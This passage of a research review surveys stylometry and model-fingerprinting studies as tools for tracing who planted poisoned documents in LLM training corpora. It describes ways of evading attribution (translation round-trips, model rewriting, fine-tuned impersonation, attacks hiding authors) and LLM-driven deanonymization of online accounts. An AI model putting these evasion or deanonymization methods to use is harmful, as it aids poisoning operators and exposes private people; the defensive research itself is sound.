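PAN is a long-running series of competitions in which teams test their methods on the same texts. The attribution tasks of 2011 and 2012 used company emails and fiction. In 2018 the organisers switched to fan fiction and chose texts to be attributed that were set in different fictional worlds from the candidates' known writing. In 2019 they added cases where none of the candidates was the author. Later competitions turned to verification, in which teams judge whether two texts have the same author. The 2022 and 2023 tasks used essays, emails, text messages and memos by 112 people, so a pair could combine two kinds of writing.

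Miralles-González and colleagues recently tested newer methods on the older attribution data, always with the true author among the candidates. The table shows how often each method chose the right author. The last column gives results for their own method, which measures how much one text helps a language model predict the wording of another.

| Data | LUAR (two versions) | STAR | Language-model probabilities (8 billion parameters) |
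|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, company emails | 16–18% | 18% | 21% |
| 2012, fiction | 39–43% | 57% | 71% |
| 2018, fan fiction | 48–55% | 63% | 70% |
| 2019, fan fiction | 62–70% | 76% | 89% |

Larger language models improved the method's results on fiction but not on the emails. The team suspects that the email collection is too messy, since it contains erroneous messages and the number of candidates varies. Text from the web is often messy too.

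Results on one collection also do not reliably predict results on another. *CROSSNEWS* (Ma, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that the PAN organisers meant the 2021 verification test to be harder than the 2020 one, but the best systems scored higher in 2021. When other researchers divided the same data differently, they found the opposite.

### Changes of genre and topic

A poisoning campaign may include forum comments, product pages and news articles, so an investigator would need to recognise a writer across genres. *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments* (Overdorf and Greenstadt, 2016) tested this on people who wrote on more than one platform, using up to 50 authors at a time. Standard methods were right 83.5% of the time when the known and questioned texts came from the same platform, but only 34.3% of the time when they came from different platforms.

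Adapting the methods raised accuracy to as much as 70%. One adaptation trained the classifier partly on other people's writing from the questioned text's platform, to learn how the platform changes everyone's style. Another combined the results of several classifiers. For accounts with thousands of words each, Overdorf and Greenstadt modified Doppelgänger Finder, an existing method for linking accounts on cybercrime forums. The method learns the style of account A and estimates the probability that A's author wrote account B's posts, then does the same in the other direction. It links the accounts if both probabilities are high. Two large groups of poisoned documents might contain enough text for this method.

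Ma and colleagues collected 100 articles and 100 tweets from each of 500 journalists and tested verification, the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. Guessing is right half the time. A classic n-gram method trained on articles scored 69.5% on pairs of articles but 52.4%, close to guessing, on an article paired with a tweet. Their best method used embeddings from a general-purpose language model instructed to look for similar style. It scored 85.8% on pairs of articles and 78.5% on an article paired with a tweet.

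It's unclear how much of that second score comes from style. Because 97.6% of these journalists wrote mainly on one topic, a system could match a sports reporter's article to a tweet about sport. The same method scored only 66.1% on pairs of tweets, which contain less subject matter to compare. That fits the idea that topic raised the score, although shorter texts would have lowered it anyway.

### Reports, speeches and tweets written by staff

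Documents from an organised campaign may resemble official reports more than personal blogs, with several people writing about one subject in a house style. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, from September 2026, tested whether individual writers remain recognisable in such prose. The researchers counted three-character sequences in each document, and a program with no information about authorship placed documents with similar counts close together on a two-dimensional map. They checked the map against the known authors with a silhouette score, which compares a document's distance from its own author's documents with its distance from the nearest other author's. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

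The clearest results came from policy reports that analysts at the Congressional Research Service wrote for the US Congress. In a set of 1,109 reports on American law by 282 analysts, the reports by the eight most prolific analysts had an average silhouette of 0.41. In a subset of short reports that shared one format, those by the seven most prolific analysts had an average of 0.47.

These groups do not appear to reflect topics, although analysts specialise. Keith Bea, for example, devoted 27 of his 29 short reports to emergencies and disasters. When the researchers regrouped the same map by official topic labels, the silhouette was −0.31. In the wider collection, reports also resembled the same analyst's work on other topics (average similarity 0.83) more than other analysts' work on the same topic (0.72). This is good evidence that individual habits can persist under a shared house style.

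It does not measure accuracy, though. The silhouettes cover only the most prolific analysts, and reports by the other 270 or so may lie among theirs on the map. Several analysts' reports also split into two or more clusters when the collection mixed formats. An investigator who didn't know the names might have counted each of those analysts as more than one person.

The researchers found a less even pattern in 886 reports that Hungary's ombudsman issued under one commissioner's name but that 75 named staff members had drafted. The reports of some of the most prolific drafters formed clear clusters, while those of others were scattered.

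Speeches were much harder to attribute. The map of 23 Donald Trump campaign speeches separated scripted from improvised ones but showed no clusters that might correspond to speechwriters. A set of 466 speeches by Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, also formed no stable clusters. The researchers suspect that editing and spoken delivery had blended the drafters' styles, but they had no record of who drafted which speech, so they could not check whether there were distinct styles to find. A poisoning campaign may therefore leave several recognisable styles if its writers work independently, but only one if a strong editor revises their work.

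Pooling short texts can make differences in style easier to detect. The researchers compared 4,000 tweets from Trump's account during the 2016 campaign, some sent from an Android phone that Trump usually used himself and others from an iPhone that staff used. On the map, the two groups had a silhouette of 0.21, which fell to 0.08 without links and hashtags. Burrows's Delta, which is based on common words, barely distinguished single tweets but separated batches of 50 almost perfectly. However, the researchers knew which phone each tweet came from when they made the batches. The iPhone's share of tweets also grew from 2% to over 70% during the campaign, so some of the difference may reflect changes over time.

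Writing style can also reveal that an operation involves fewer people than it appears to. Brennan and colleagues quote Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former WikiLeaks spokesman, who wrote that stylometry would have shown that the same two people were behind all the project's press releases and correspondence.

### People who disguise their style

None of those writers had been asked to disguise their writing style. Brennan and colleagues recruited 45 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and collected about 6,500 words of each person's existing formal writing. Each participant then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In the first, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, without advice on how to do so. In the second, they described their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of *The Road*. The task took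 about an hour.

The team tested three attribution methods on groups of 5 to 40 candidates. On passages whose writers had tried to hide their style, the strongest method, a classifier with 557 features, stayed above chance, while the other two fell to about chance. When the team added McCarthy to the candidates, the methods attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The strongest method generally made this mistake about half as often as the others.

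Most participants disguised their writing in simple ways, such as with shorter sentences and plainer words. The classifiers often attributed the disguised passages to the same few participants, apparently because of those participants' normal style. In a real investigation, such people could be falsely accused.

The experiment had no control group. The participants' existing writing covered subjects of their own choosing, while the new passages answered set questions, so a classifier might have been less accurate on the new passages even if nobody had disguised their style. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) added a control group. Its new participants all described their neighbourhood, and were randomly assigned to hide their style, imitate McCarthy, or write with no instruction about style.

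With ten candidates, the classifier identified 40% of the undisguised essays and about 20% of each kind of disguised essay, compared with 10% for guessing. The same classifier had identified 83% of the original participants' existing writing among 45 candidates, so the new task, rather than the disguise, probably caused much of the fall in the first experiment. The percentages are rough because the three groups contained only 17 to 27 people, with one essay each, but the replication suggests that an amateur's disguise halves accuracy rather than eliminating it.

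Machine translation can disguise a writer's style automatically. Brennan and colleagues translated passages into German or Japanese and back into English, which lowered the accuracy of two of their methods from about 65% to around 50%. They considered this too little protection. In the replication, which used a newer version of Google's translator, a round trip through Japanese helped about as much as imitation. When Wang tried a round trip through German in the simulated search for the writer of the Glassdoor review, the true writer dropped from first to third place among 17 candidates. Translation sometimes leaves spelling mistakes intact, which could still identify the writer.

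### Detecting the disguise

Analysts may be able to recognise that a writer is disguising their style even if they cannot identify the writer. Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in a survey of text analysis for cybercrime investigations, describe a test in which the linguist Patrick Juola correctly classified five of six deceptive documents and 22 of 28 honest ones. His method therefore flagged 83% of deceptive documents and 21% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4. At those rates, if one document in 1,000 were deceptive, over 99% of the flagged documents would be honest.

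Even that ratio may be too high, because a detector could have learned to recognise responses to the set questions rather than deception. The disguised passages in these experiments answered the same few questions, while the honest samples were older work on other subjects.

A technique called unmasking tests for a disguise that changes only a few features. A program learns to tell two texts apart, discards the features that helped most, and repeats the process. If the texts have different authors, many differences remain and accuracy declines slowly. If they have one author who altered a few habits, accuracy drops sharply once those features are gone. Peersman and colleagues report that unmasking exposed an earlier attempt to disguise the disputed Federalist Papers. That attempt made Hamilton look like the author with only 14 changes per 1,000 words, but Brennan and colleagues point out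 that it altered the measurements and not the text itself.

Disguising a writing style could hinder attribution more than it hinders grouping documents by the same author. Juola concluded that people trying to write differently tend to do so in a recognisable way, and an operator who used the same disguise throughout would give the documents a new shared style. However, unrelated people may disguise themselves in the same way, so their documents could be grouped together by mistake. To avoid being grouped, an operator would need to vary the disguise between documents, which none of these experiments asked participants to do at length.

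### Matching people by what they disclose

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, obtained much higher success rates by using language models to link online accounts. A model first summarises what each account reveals about its owner. The system turns the summaries into embeddings and finds the closest candidates. A model then compares those candidates and chooses one or declines to answer. Finally, the system scores its confidence, so that the team can set the minimum confidence required to name anyone.

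In the main test, the team tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The team knew the correct matches because the users had linked the two accounts themselves, and it removed names, links and other direct identifiers before the test. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method that compares lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages. Without the model's comparison of candidates, the system found 4.4%.

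A second test split the activity of 9,781 users of the discussion site Reddit into two parts, one from its largest film community and the other from five smaller film communities. At 99% precision, the system linked the two parts for only 2.8% of users. Success depended heavily on how many films a user had mentioned in both parts. At 90% precision, the system linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both parts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

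Almost all of this success came from what people disclosed. Lermen and colleagues state that their main signal is the content of the posts, and they leave combining content and style to future work. A LinkedIn profile lists jobs and schools to compare with a forum user's biography, but contains little prose. In the Reddit test, the summaries contained only film titles, ratings and reviews, so the 2.8% doesn't measure style either. The summaries in some other tests could mention writing style, but the team did not measure how much that contributed.

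A rough comparison with the 2012 blog study suggests that style alone links far fewer accounts than the evidence the language models used. Using only style, Narayanan's team correctly linked different blogs by the same person about 12% of the time among 100,000 blogs, or about 6% when they required a precision of just over 50%. In a pool of similar size, the language models linked 54% of the LinkedIn profiles at 90% precision. The comparison favours the language models, because people who link their forum account to LinkedIn probably disclose more than most.

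Lermen and colleagues also considered searches in which most people have no match in the pool. They calculated precision as:

precision = π × T / (π × T + π × M + (1 − π) × F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match. Among those people, the system links a share T to the correct account and a share M to the wrong one. F is the share of people without a match whom the system links to an account anyway. The researchers estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find at least 9% of matches at 90% precision.

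That would require F to be at most about one in a million. The team tested about 5,000 people who had no match, and one false link among them would have put precision at about 4%. The estimate therefore rests on seeing no false links at the strictest setting, and 5,000 people are far too few to establish a rate of one in a million.

Poisoned documents will often contain few personal facts to match. The corpus may also omit the username that links a comment to its writer's other posts. If the original site is still online, an investigator could apply the method to the whole account, but a careful operator may have invented the account's biography.

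Other researchers have tried to add style analysis to such systems. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) proposes an agent that measures vocabulary, grammar and readability with ordinary software and has a language model describe the tone. The model then uses the measurements and the description to compare two texts. The measurements are meant to compensate for the vague or invented descriptions of style that language models can give.

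### What courts require

Under the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, US federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) lists the factors they consider: whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists accept it. Mikros concludes that authorship methods need validation with clearly reported error rates.

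A method's error rate depends on the kind of text and its language. The n-gram method, for example, was less accurate on tweets than on articles. Mikros describes a study in which people wrote on the same topics in both English and Greek, and attribution was significantly more accurate in English. Validation therefore has to use texts that resemble those in the case.

By that standard, none of the methods in these experiments is ready to identify the writer of a poisoned web document. Methods that produce a likelihood ratio are the closest to ready, because an analyst can calibrate them on similar texts and publish how often the ratios are misleading. Such results exist for LambdaG on twelve collections, but nobody seems to have validated it on text extracted for a pretraining corpus. Systems that only rank candidates are less ready, because they always produce a top match. Lermen and colleagues'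 system can be scored for precision on a test set, but it mostly measures something other than style.

Older forensic work often relied on an expert's reading. In the Unabomber case, twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked the manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings. Shared phrases like these can be persuasive, but they do not provide an error rate. Courts also risk accepting a method too early. In the 1990s, English courts admitted evidence from cusum, a technique that tracks how steady a writer's habits are. Critics later attacked its accuracy, and a major controversy followed.

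Brennan and colleagues advise against relying on stylometry when a case demands high certainty, unless there is almost no chance that the writer altered their style. A developer removing documents from a corpus can tolerate more mistakes, because losing some unpoisoned pages does little harm. Publicly naming an operator requires a level of certainty closer to that of evidence in court, and an operator has a strong reason to disguise their writing.

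## Tests of whether a person's style survives a language model

The people in those experiments chose their own words. An operator can instead have a language model write documents from instructions, rewrite a person's drafts, or imitate somebody else. Stylometry can then find the operator only through traces of them that remain in the text.

### What rewriting removes

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories came from sources such as Reddit and transcribed oral histories, and averaged 244 words. Each model received every story three times, with prompts to improve it, to rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice. This produced 2,700 rewrites.

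When asked to improve a story, all three models shifted each of the study's 13 style markers in the same direction. On average, the share of function words fell by 8% and contractions by 31%, while commas rose by 67% and a measure of vocabulary diversity by 53%. A plain request to rewrite had almost the same effect. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice shrank the changes by about a third, but most markers still moved the same way. Delta and LambdaG both rely heavily on function words, so these changes affect what they measure.

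Van Nuenen then checked which of the 300 originals was closest in style to each "improved" story. The closest original was the true source for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by random guessing. A version of Delta gave similar results.

This test had only one story per person, so it matched texts rather than authors. It also gave no figure for how well the same measurements would link two untouched stories by one writer. The measurements were coarse. They recorded average word length and how varied a text's character sequences were, but not which sequences it contained.

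In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested two attribution methods on messages before and after a model rewrote them for clarity and professionalism. One method was LUAR, the neural network trained on Reddit posts, and the other was a classifier that counts character and word sequences. Each method was given a separate collection of each person's original writing and had to identify who wrote each message.

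| Texts | Authors | Guessing | LUAR, before and after rewriting | Sequence counts, before and after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 2% | 82% → 15% | 81% → 43% |
| Work emails | 20 | 5% | 71% → 19% | 94% → 65% |
| News articles | 25 | 4% | 71% → 70% | 91% → 81% |

LUAR's accuracy on news hardly changed because each journalist covered a fixed subject, which the rewriting did not change. A third method, which used only function words, became much less accurate on the same articles. A poisoning campaign also tends to stick to a subject, so LUAR might group its documents even after rewriting, though probably along with innocent documents on the same subject.

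A small model with 1.5 billion parameters did most of the rewriting, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash caused similar losses. Lighter editing did much less damage. A conventional grammar corrector lowered LUAR's accuracy on blogs by 15 percentage points, while the full rewrite lowered it by 66.5.

Pooling documents helped less with rewritten posts than with the originals. With 20 bloggers, LUAR identified everyone from eight original posts each, but its accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off at about 50%. That is still ten times better than guessing, so some of a writer's style survives the rewriting. Pooling presumably cannot undo a change that the model makes to every post.

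These figures apply when an investigator has samples of a suspect's own writing and compares them with rewritten documents. Grouping requires comparing rewritten documents with one another. Malik and Awan found that rewriting made texts harder to tell apart, which suggests that grouping would be harder too. They did not measure how well one person's rewrites group together.

### Text that a model wrote and text that it edited

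*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared 14 features across about 5,000 human texts, 40,000 texts that eight models wrote from scratch, and 273,000 edited versions of human texts. The texts ranged from Wikipedia articles to Reddit stories.

Text that a model wrote from scratch usually had a more varied vocabulary than human text and spread its word use more evenly. A simple classifier distinguished the two with 92% accuracy overall, but only 79% for one of the eight models. Editing, by contrast, increased vocabulary diversity only slightly and made word use less even. Its largest effect was to reduce the share of content words, which carry a text's subject matter.

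The classifier separated edited text from generated text with an AUC of 0.98, but was worse at separating edited text from human text (0.80). A neural detector that reads the raw text did better on the second task (0.97). Edited documents therefore stay fairly close to their human originals on these 14 features. The team never tried to tell one human writer from another, so the results don't show whether the authors of edited documents remain identifiable.

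The two studies of rewriting also got opposite results for function words, which became less common in van Nuenen's rewrites but more common in Shan and colleagues' edited texts. The studies used different models, prompts and kinds of text, any of which could explain the conflict. An investigator therefore can't work out a standard editing effect and subtract it to recover the original style.

Some writing habits are shared by a group, such as people with the same native language. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to recognise a researcher's native language from an English abstract, using eight groups that counted American and British English separately. On abstracts from 2015 or earlier, one classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.73. After GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, the score fell to 0.46, still well above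 the roughly 0.125 expected from guessing.

After the rewriting, the share of Chinese authors' abstracts that the classifier recognised fell from 92% to 53%, and the share for British authors fell from 56% to 11%. Of the abstracts it labelled Chinese, 92% were still correctly labelled. The test used equal numbers in each group, and the researchers had inferred native languages from names and workplaces. The classifiers also read whole abstracts, so subject matter may have helped. Such evidence could at best narrow down an operator's background, since millions of people share a native language.

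### People who edit a model's draft

An operator might also have staff correct what a model writes. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people doing something similar. The participants wrote some short personal texts alone, such as wedding vows or an apology. For others, they supplied the details, received a model's draft of about 150 words, and edited it to sound like themselves. The team measured similarity with LUAR.

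Editing moved the drafts closer to the participant's own unassisted style than to other participants' styles, so people were adding something individual and not just making the text sound more human. But the edited drafts remained much closer to the model's writing than to the participant's own, and they resembled other people's edited drafts more than the editor's unassisted writing. The participants did not seem to notice, and rated their edited drafts just as true to their style as the texts they had written alone.

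A group of similar edited documents could therefore come from several people who started with the same model. The edits left more personal traces. Typos and unusual punctuation made a draft more like that particular editor's other writing, and some participants added British spelling or religious phrases.

These participants were trying to sound like themselves, which an operator's staff would have no reason to do. But LUAR may have understated the similarity, because the edited and unassisted texts were for different tasks. The study's hypotheses also did not cover whether two drafts edited by one person are more alike than drafts edited by two different people, which is the most useful comparison for grouping.

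### Imitating someone else

An operator who wanted to shift the blame could ask a model to write like another person. Zeng and Nini tested this with work emails, text messages and tweets. They gave GPT-4o samples of the target's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text to match. The simplest prompt was a single sentence. In the most elaborate procedure, the model proposed several plans, voted for one, wrote five versions and voted again. Zeng and Nini then checked the results with six methods for verifying whether the target had written a text.

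Most of the likelihood ratios supported the hypothesis that the texts had different authors. The weakest method, a neural network called AdHominem, often gave inconclusive results. No prompt consistently outperformed the others.

This is compatible with the heavy losses from rewriting, because a text loses its author's style by moving away from their habits in any direction, which is easier than matching another person's habits. In *PersonalBench*, a model's imitations of bloggers had an average LUAR similarity of only about 0.5 to the target's real posts, lower than the 0.626 between real posts by different bloggers.

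A verification method that rejected everything written by a model would therefore score badly on the first kind of test, because it would miss the real author, and well on the second, because it would reject the imitation. In Zeng and Nini's experiment, LUAR's rate of correct rejections on emails was 69% higher for imitations than for real messages by different people. GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it imitated, who repeated themselves as people normally do. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and a similar system, STAR, were partly detecting machine-written text. If so, both systems might do worse when the target also writes with a model's help.

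The experiment covered only prompting, with one model that is now old, and all imitations of a given kind were rewrites of a single source text. Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026). They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles, showed each model three reviews by one reviewer, and asked for a review of a different type of product. An imitation counted as successful if LUAR placed it close enough to the real reviews to pass as the same author's.

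Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, and the other four models between 0% and 1.5%. But Gemini had copied many sentences from the samples. With the simpler prompt, the team counted 743 exact matches, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same people. Explicitly telling it not to copy lowered the count only to 690. If the target's writing is public, an investigator could find copied sentences with an ordinary text search.

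*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models struggle to imitate ordinary people's writing from a few samples. Gupta and Ishihara note that the models in that study did better with news and email than with blogs and forums.

More determined attacks can work. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study in which Alperin and colleagues used open-source models to attack authorship verification systems. The best attacks hid the author 92% of the time and passed the text off as someone else's 78% of the time. Hiding was again easier than impersonation, but the 78% impersonation rate is far above anything in the prompting experiments, so the failures of simple prompts don't show that a skilled operator would fail.

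An operator could also fine-tune a model on the target's writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) studied models fine-tuned to write like particular authors. Before fine-tuning, readers with creative-writing degrees tended to reject passages that an AI detector rated as machine-written. Stylistic features, especially clichés, accounted for 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, these features accounted for about 1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning reduces the artificial features of the text rather than just hiding them.

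If verification methods reject imitations partly because they sound artificial, fine-tuning could remove much of that protection. However, the study relied on readers and AI detectors, and no one seems to have published a test of the verification methods that Zeng and Nini used against a model fine-tuned on one ordinary person's writing. Newer models may also sound less artificial even without fine-tuning. Mikros describes a Japanese study in which text by OpenAI's o1 was closer to human writing than text by GPT-4o.

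### What an operator might still leave behind

Even when a model writes every word, the operator chooses the instructions, but their exact wording seems to leave little trace in the style. In van Nuenen's experiment, instructions to "improve" and to "rewrite" had nearly the same effect. In Gupta and Ishihara's, the reviews produced by simple prompts and by detailed ones largely overlapped on a map of style.

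Sample texts in a prompt may leave a stronger trace. The generated posts in *PersonalBench* were all unlike real human writing, but they differed according to which blogger the model was imitating. Posts imitating the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for posts imitating different bloggers, and LUAR distinguished the two kinds of pair with an AUC of 0.918. Mikros likewise found that GPT-4o's imitations of a literary author grouped together and apart from the author's real work. An operator who used the same samples throughout a campaign might therefore produce texts that are recognisable as a group, even if they don't sound like the person who wrote the samples.

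Some of that similarity probably comes from subject matter. The prompts in *PersonalBench* summarised the target blogger's own posts, so imitations of one person would tend to cover the same topics. A method with an AUC of 0.918 is much too inaccurate for searching a whole corpus, but it might help an investigator who has already narrowed the search to a few hundred suspicious documents written by the same model.

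A text's subject survives rewriting much better than its style does. In van Nuenen's experiment, the average similarity in meaning between a rewrite and its source was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. An investigator who found an earlier version of a poisoned document could probably match it to the rewrite by content. Without one, a shared subject is only weak evidence of a common source.

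Recurring errors and hand edits are most useful for identifying a writer if they enter the text after the model's last revision. In one of van Nuenen's examples, GPT-5.4 corrected the writer's mistakes as it revised the rest of the prose. Typos survived in Baumler and colleagues' study because people made the final changes. That study provides some evidence that such edits help identify an individual, but an operator who publishes a model's output automatically makes no such edits.

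None of these experiments tested templates, such as a fixed order of headings or a standard closing paragraph that an operator's software adds to every page. They also did not test whether operators who use the same model for the same purpose can still be told apart by their habits. Researchers could test this by asking several teams to promote one claim with one model, letting each team design its own prompts and templates, and then trying to sort the documents by team. Because the claim and the model would be the same, any success would have to come from the teams' own choices.

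## Tests of identifying the model that wrote a text, and of forging its style

A language model that rewrites a person's draft removes much of the writer's style and adds habits of its own. An investigator can instead look for the model's fingerprint, the set of habits of wording and form that identify it. Some are easy to spot. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) describes how GPT-5.2 kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated" when it analysed political claims. Most of these habits are statistical and take a trained classifier to find.

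### How a classifier learns a fingerprint

Researchers usually give several models the same prompts, label each answer with the model that wrote it, and train a classifier to predict the label. Because all the models answer the same prompts, the classifier can't succeed just by recognising the subject. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, all made by different companies, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

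Shuffling the words in each answer barely lowered the accuracy, so a large part of the fingerprint must be the model's choice of words. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the answers. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found that simpler features, such as n-grams and parts of speech, also help to predict which model wrote a text, and that related models tend to have similar fingerprints.

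Differences in training data only partly explain why models write differently. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on the same data and could still tell their texts apart. Even a different random seed, which sets the arbitrary choices made during training, could be enough to make the texts distinguishable.

The settings that control how a trained model picks its words leave much less of a trace. Sun and colleagues compared four common ways of picking words in a single model, and their classifier told pairs of them apart only 50–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two operators who use the same model with different settings will therefore have practically the same fingerprint.

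### Paraphrase, short texts and related models

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (October 2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues measured how much of a model's fingerprint survives when someone alters the text. Eight models from eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, each answered 799 mostly open-ended prompts. The team trained a simple classifier on word choice, grammar, layout and meaning, and tested it on answers to prompts it had not seen.

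| Version of the answers | Right model named (guessing: 12.5%) |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 81.4% |
| Opening and closing words and formatting removed | 71.9% |
| The same, in lower case and without punctuation | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased by another model | 71.9% |
| Fully paraphrased, then stripped of all these surface cues | 55.9% |

Corpus builders remove most formatting when they extract text from web pages, so the second row is a better guide than the first to what an investigator could achieve on undisguised text. The result in the last row is still more than four times better than guessing, so an operator who paraphrases everything would make the generating model harder to identify but would not hide it completely.

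The type of writing task made as much difference as the disguise. When the team trained the classifier on other collections of prompts, it identified the right model for 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice and 87.8% of creative writing, but only 35.9% of texts when the models had to rewrite a passage and 39.4% when they had to combine notes from several sources. Rewriting and combining notes leave a model less freedom. An operator who supplies a claim and some talking points sets a similar task, so accuracy on text from a poisoning campaign may be closer to the lower figures. Accuracy also varied by model. The classifier recognised Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75% of the rewriting tasks and all of the note-combining ones, but Qwen3 in only 12.5% and 40%.

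Short texts are also harder to attribute. When answers had been paraphrased and stripped, the classifier was right about half the time given the whole answer, but only about 22% of the time given 50 words from the beginning or middle, and 27% given 50 words from the end. A planted reader comment may well be no longer than 50 words.

Fingerprints also exist in other languages. A classifier trained and tested on Persian answers was right 86.4% of the time, and one for Chinese was right 83.6% of the time. But accuracy fell to between 20% and 39% when Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier in one language and tested it in another. An investigator who has learned a model's habits from a campaign's English pages would need new samples to recognize the model in the campaign's pages in other languages.

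Closely related models are hard to tell apart even in unaltered text. The classifier distinguished between pairs of Llama models with 61–72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After paraphrasing and stripping, accuracy fell to 55–60%. Investigators may therefore be able to trace a document to the Llama family but not to a specific Llama model.

### New versions, distilled models and private models

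A corpus contains text by many versions of each model, including some released after the investigator trained a classifier. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method designed to handle this. ATLAS adapts a separate copy of a language model to each of five model families, so that each copy predicts one family's text well. It then checks which copy best predicts each token of a questioned text, and limits how much any single token can count.

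The test texts were about 90 to 220 words long. ATLAS identified the right model family 99.7% of the time when the model versions and kinds of text were familiar. Its accuracy fell only to 98.0% on unfamiliar kinds of text, but to 84.3% on newer model versions and 74.3% with both changes. The best competing methods scored 72.0% on newer versions and 65.3% with both changes. A classifier that nobody updates will therefore become less accurate, but it can still be useful.

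Fingerprints can also pass from one model to another through distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", often on text the teacher wrote. Ko and colleagues tested six students whose teachers were known, and ATLAS matched between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to the right teacher's family. A student can still have habits that distinguish it from its teacher. In three other teacher–student pairs, Modarres and colleagues told the two apart 74.6%, 77.9% and 99.6% of the time.

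An operator can also fine-tune an open model in private. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *PhantomHunter* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already had over 60,000 models derived from Llama. They found that a fine-tuned model's word probabilities stay closer to those of its base model than to those of other families. Fine-tuning also made ordinary detectors of machine-written text much less reliable. The accuracy of one fell by 41% after the team fine-tuned a Llama model on 11.3 million tokens. Their own detector, which looks for traits shared by a model family, achieved F1 scores of over 96% at telling human from machine text. Those scores do not measure how well it identifies the model that wrote a text.

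Whether an investigator could recognise a particular private model depends on how much the operator changed it. Modarres and colleagues tested LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on maths problems and varied the strength of the add-on. Averaged over all strengths, a classifier using word choice distinguished the adapted Llama from its base with 60% accuracy and the adapted Qwen from its base with 70%. For Llama, neighbouring strengths were close to indistinguishable. If the classifier's mistakes are equally common in both directions, 60% accuracy means a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and 70% means 2.3. Heavier retraining can leave a much clearer mark, as the pair with 99.6% accuracy shows.

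The investigator would also need samples of the private model's writing. Because the model is out of reach, these would have to be documents already known to belong to the campaign. Modarres's team trained on about 640 answers from each model in each round of testing, more than the 250 documents that can install a simple backdoor.

### When the true model is not on the list

Almost all of these tests use a closed list of candidate models. The model that wrote a web text may not be on the investigator's list, because new models appear constantly and some are private.

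*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of leaving the true model off the list of candidates. The researchers had ten models write whole books, averaging 49,000 words. They trained each method on nine of the models and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each model in turn. A method could decline to answer if its confidence was too low, which was the correct response for the missing model. Four strong methods had F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96 when the true model was on the list, but only 0.28 to 0.49 when it was missing. The scores varied a lot between repetitions, but the drop is too large to dismiss. A web page also provides far less evidence than a book.

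The methods often chose a model from the same family as the missing one, which could still help an investigator who only wants the family. But one method scored only 0.16 on books by people, where declining was again the right response. A new method by Shetty and colleagues rejected all the human books but scored at most 0.58 on missing models. Most of the human books were presumably old, since they came from a free library of classic works.

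More training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in six languages with five models. In Italian, Chinese and English, one neural classifier did worse on texts from models missing from its training data when it was trained on more books. The team suspects that it became overconfident and forced unfamiliar texts into the categories it was trained on.

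Such a mistake can look convincing. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS only on text by GPT, Claude and Gemini, then gave it text by other companies' models. It assigned 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts, 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's and 84.7% of GLM 5.2's to Claude, and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. The system could reject a text that matched none of its candidates well, but it rejected at most 0.4% of these four models' texts. It rejected 68.2% and 74.6% of the texts by two other models.

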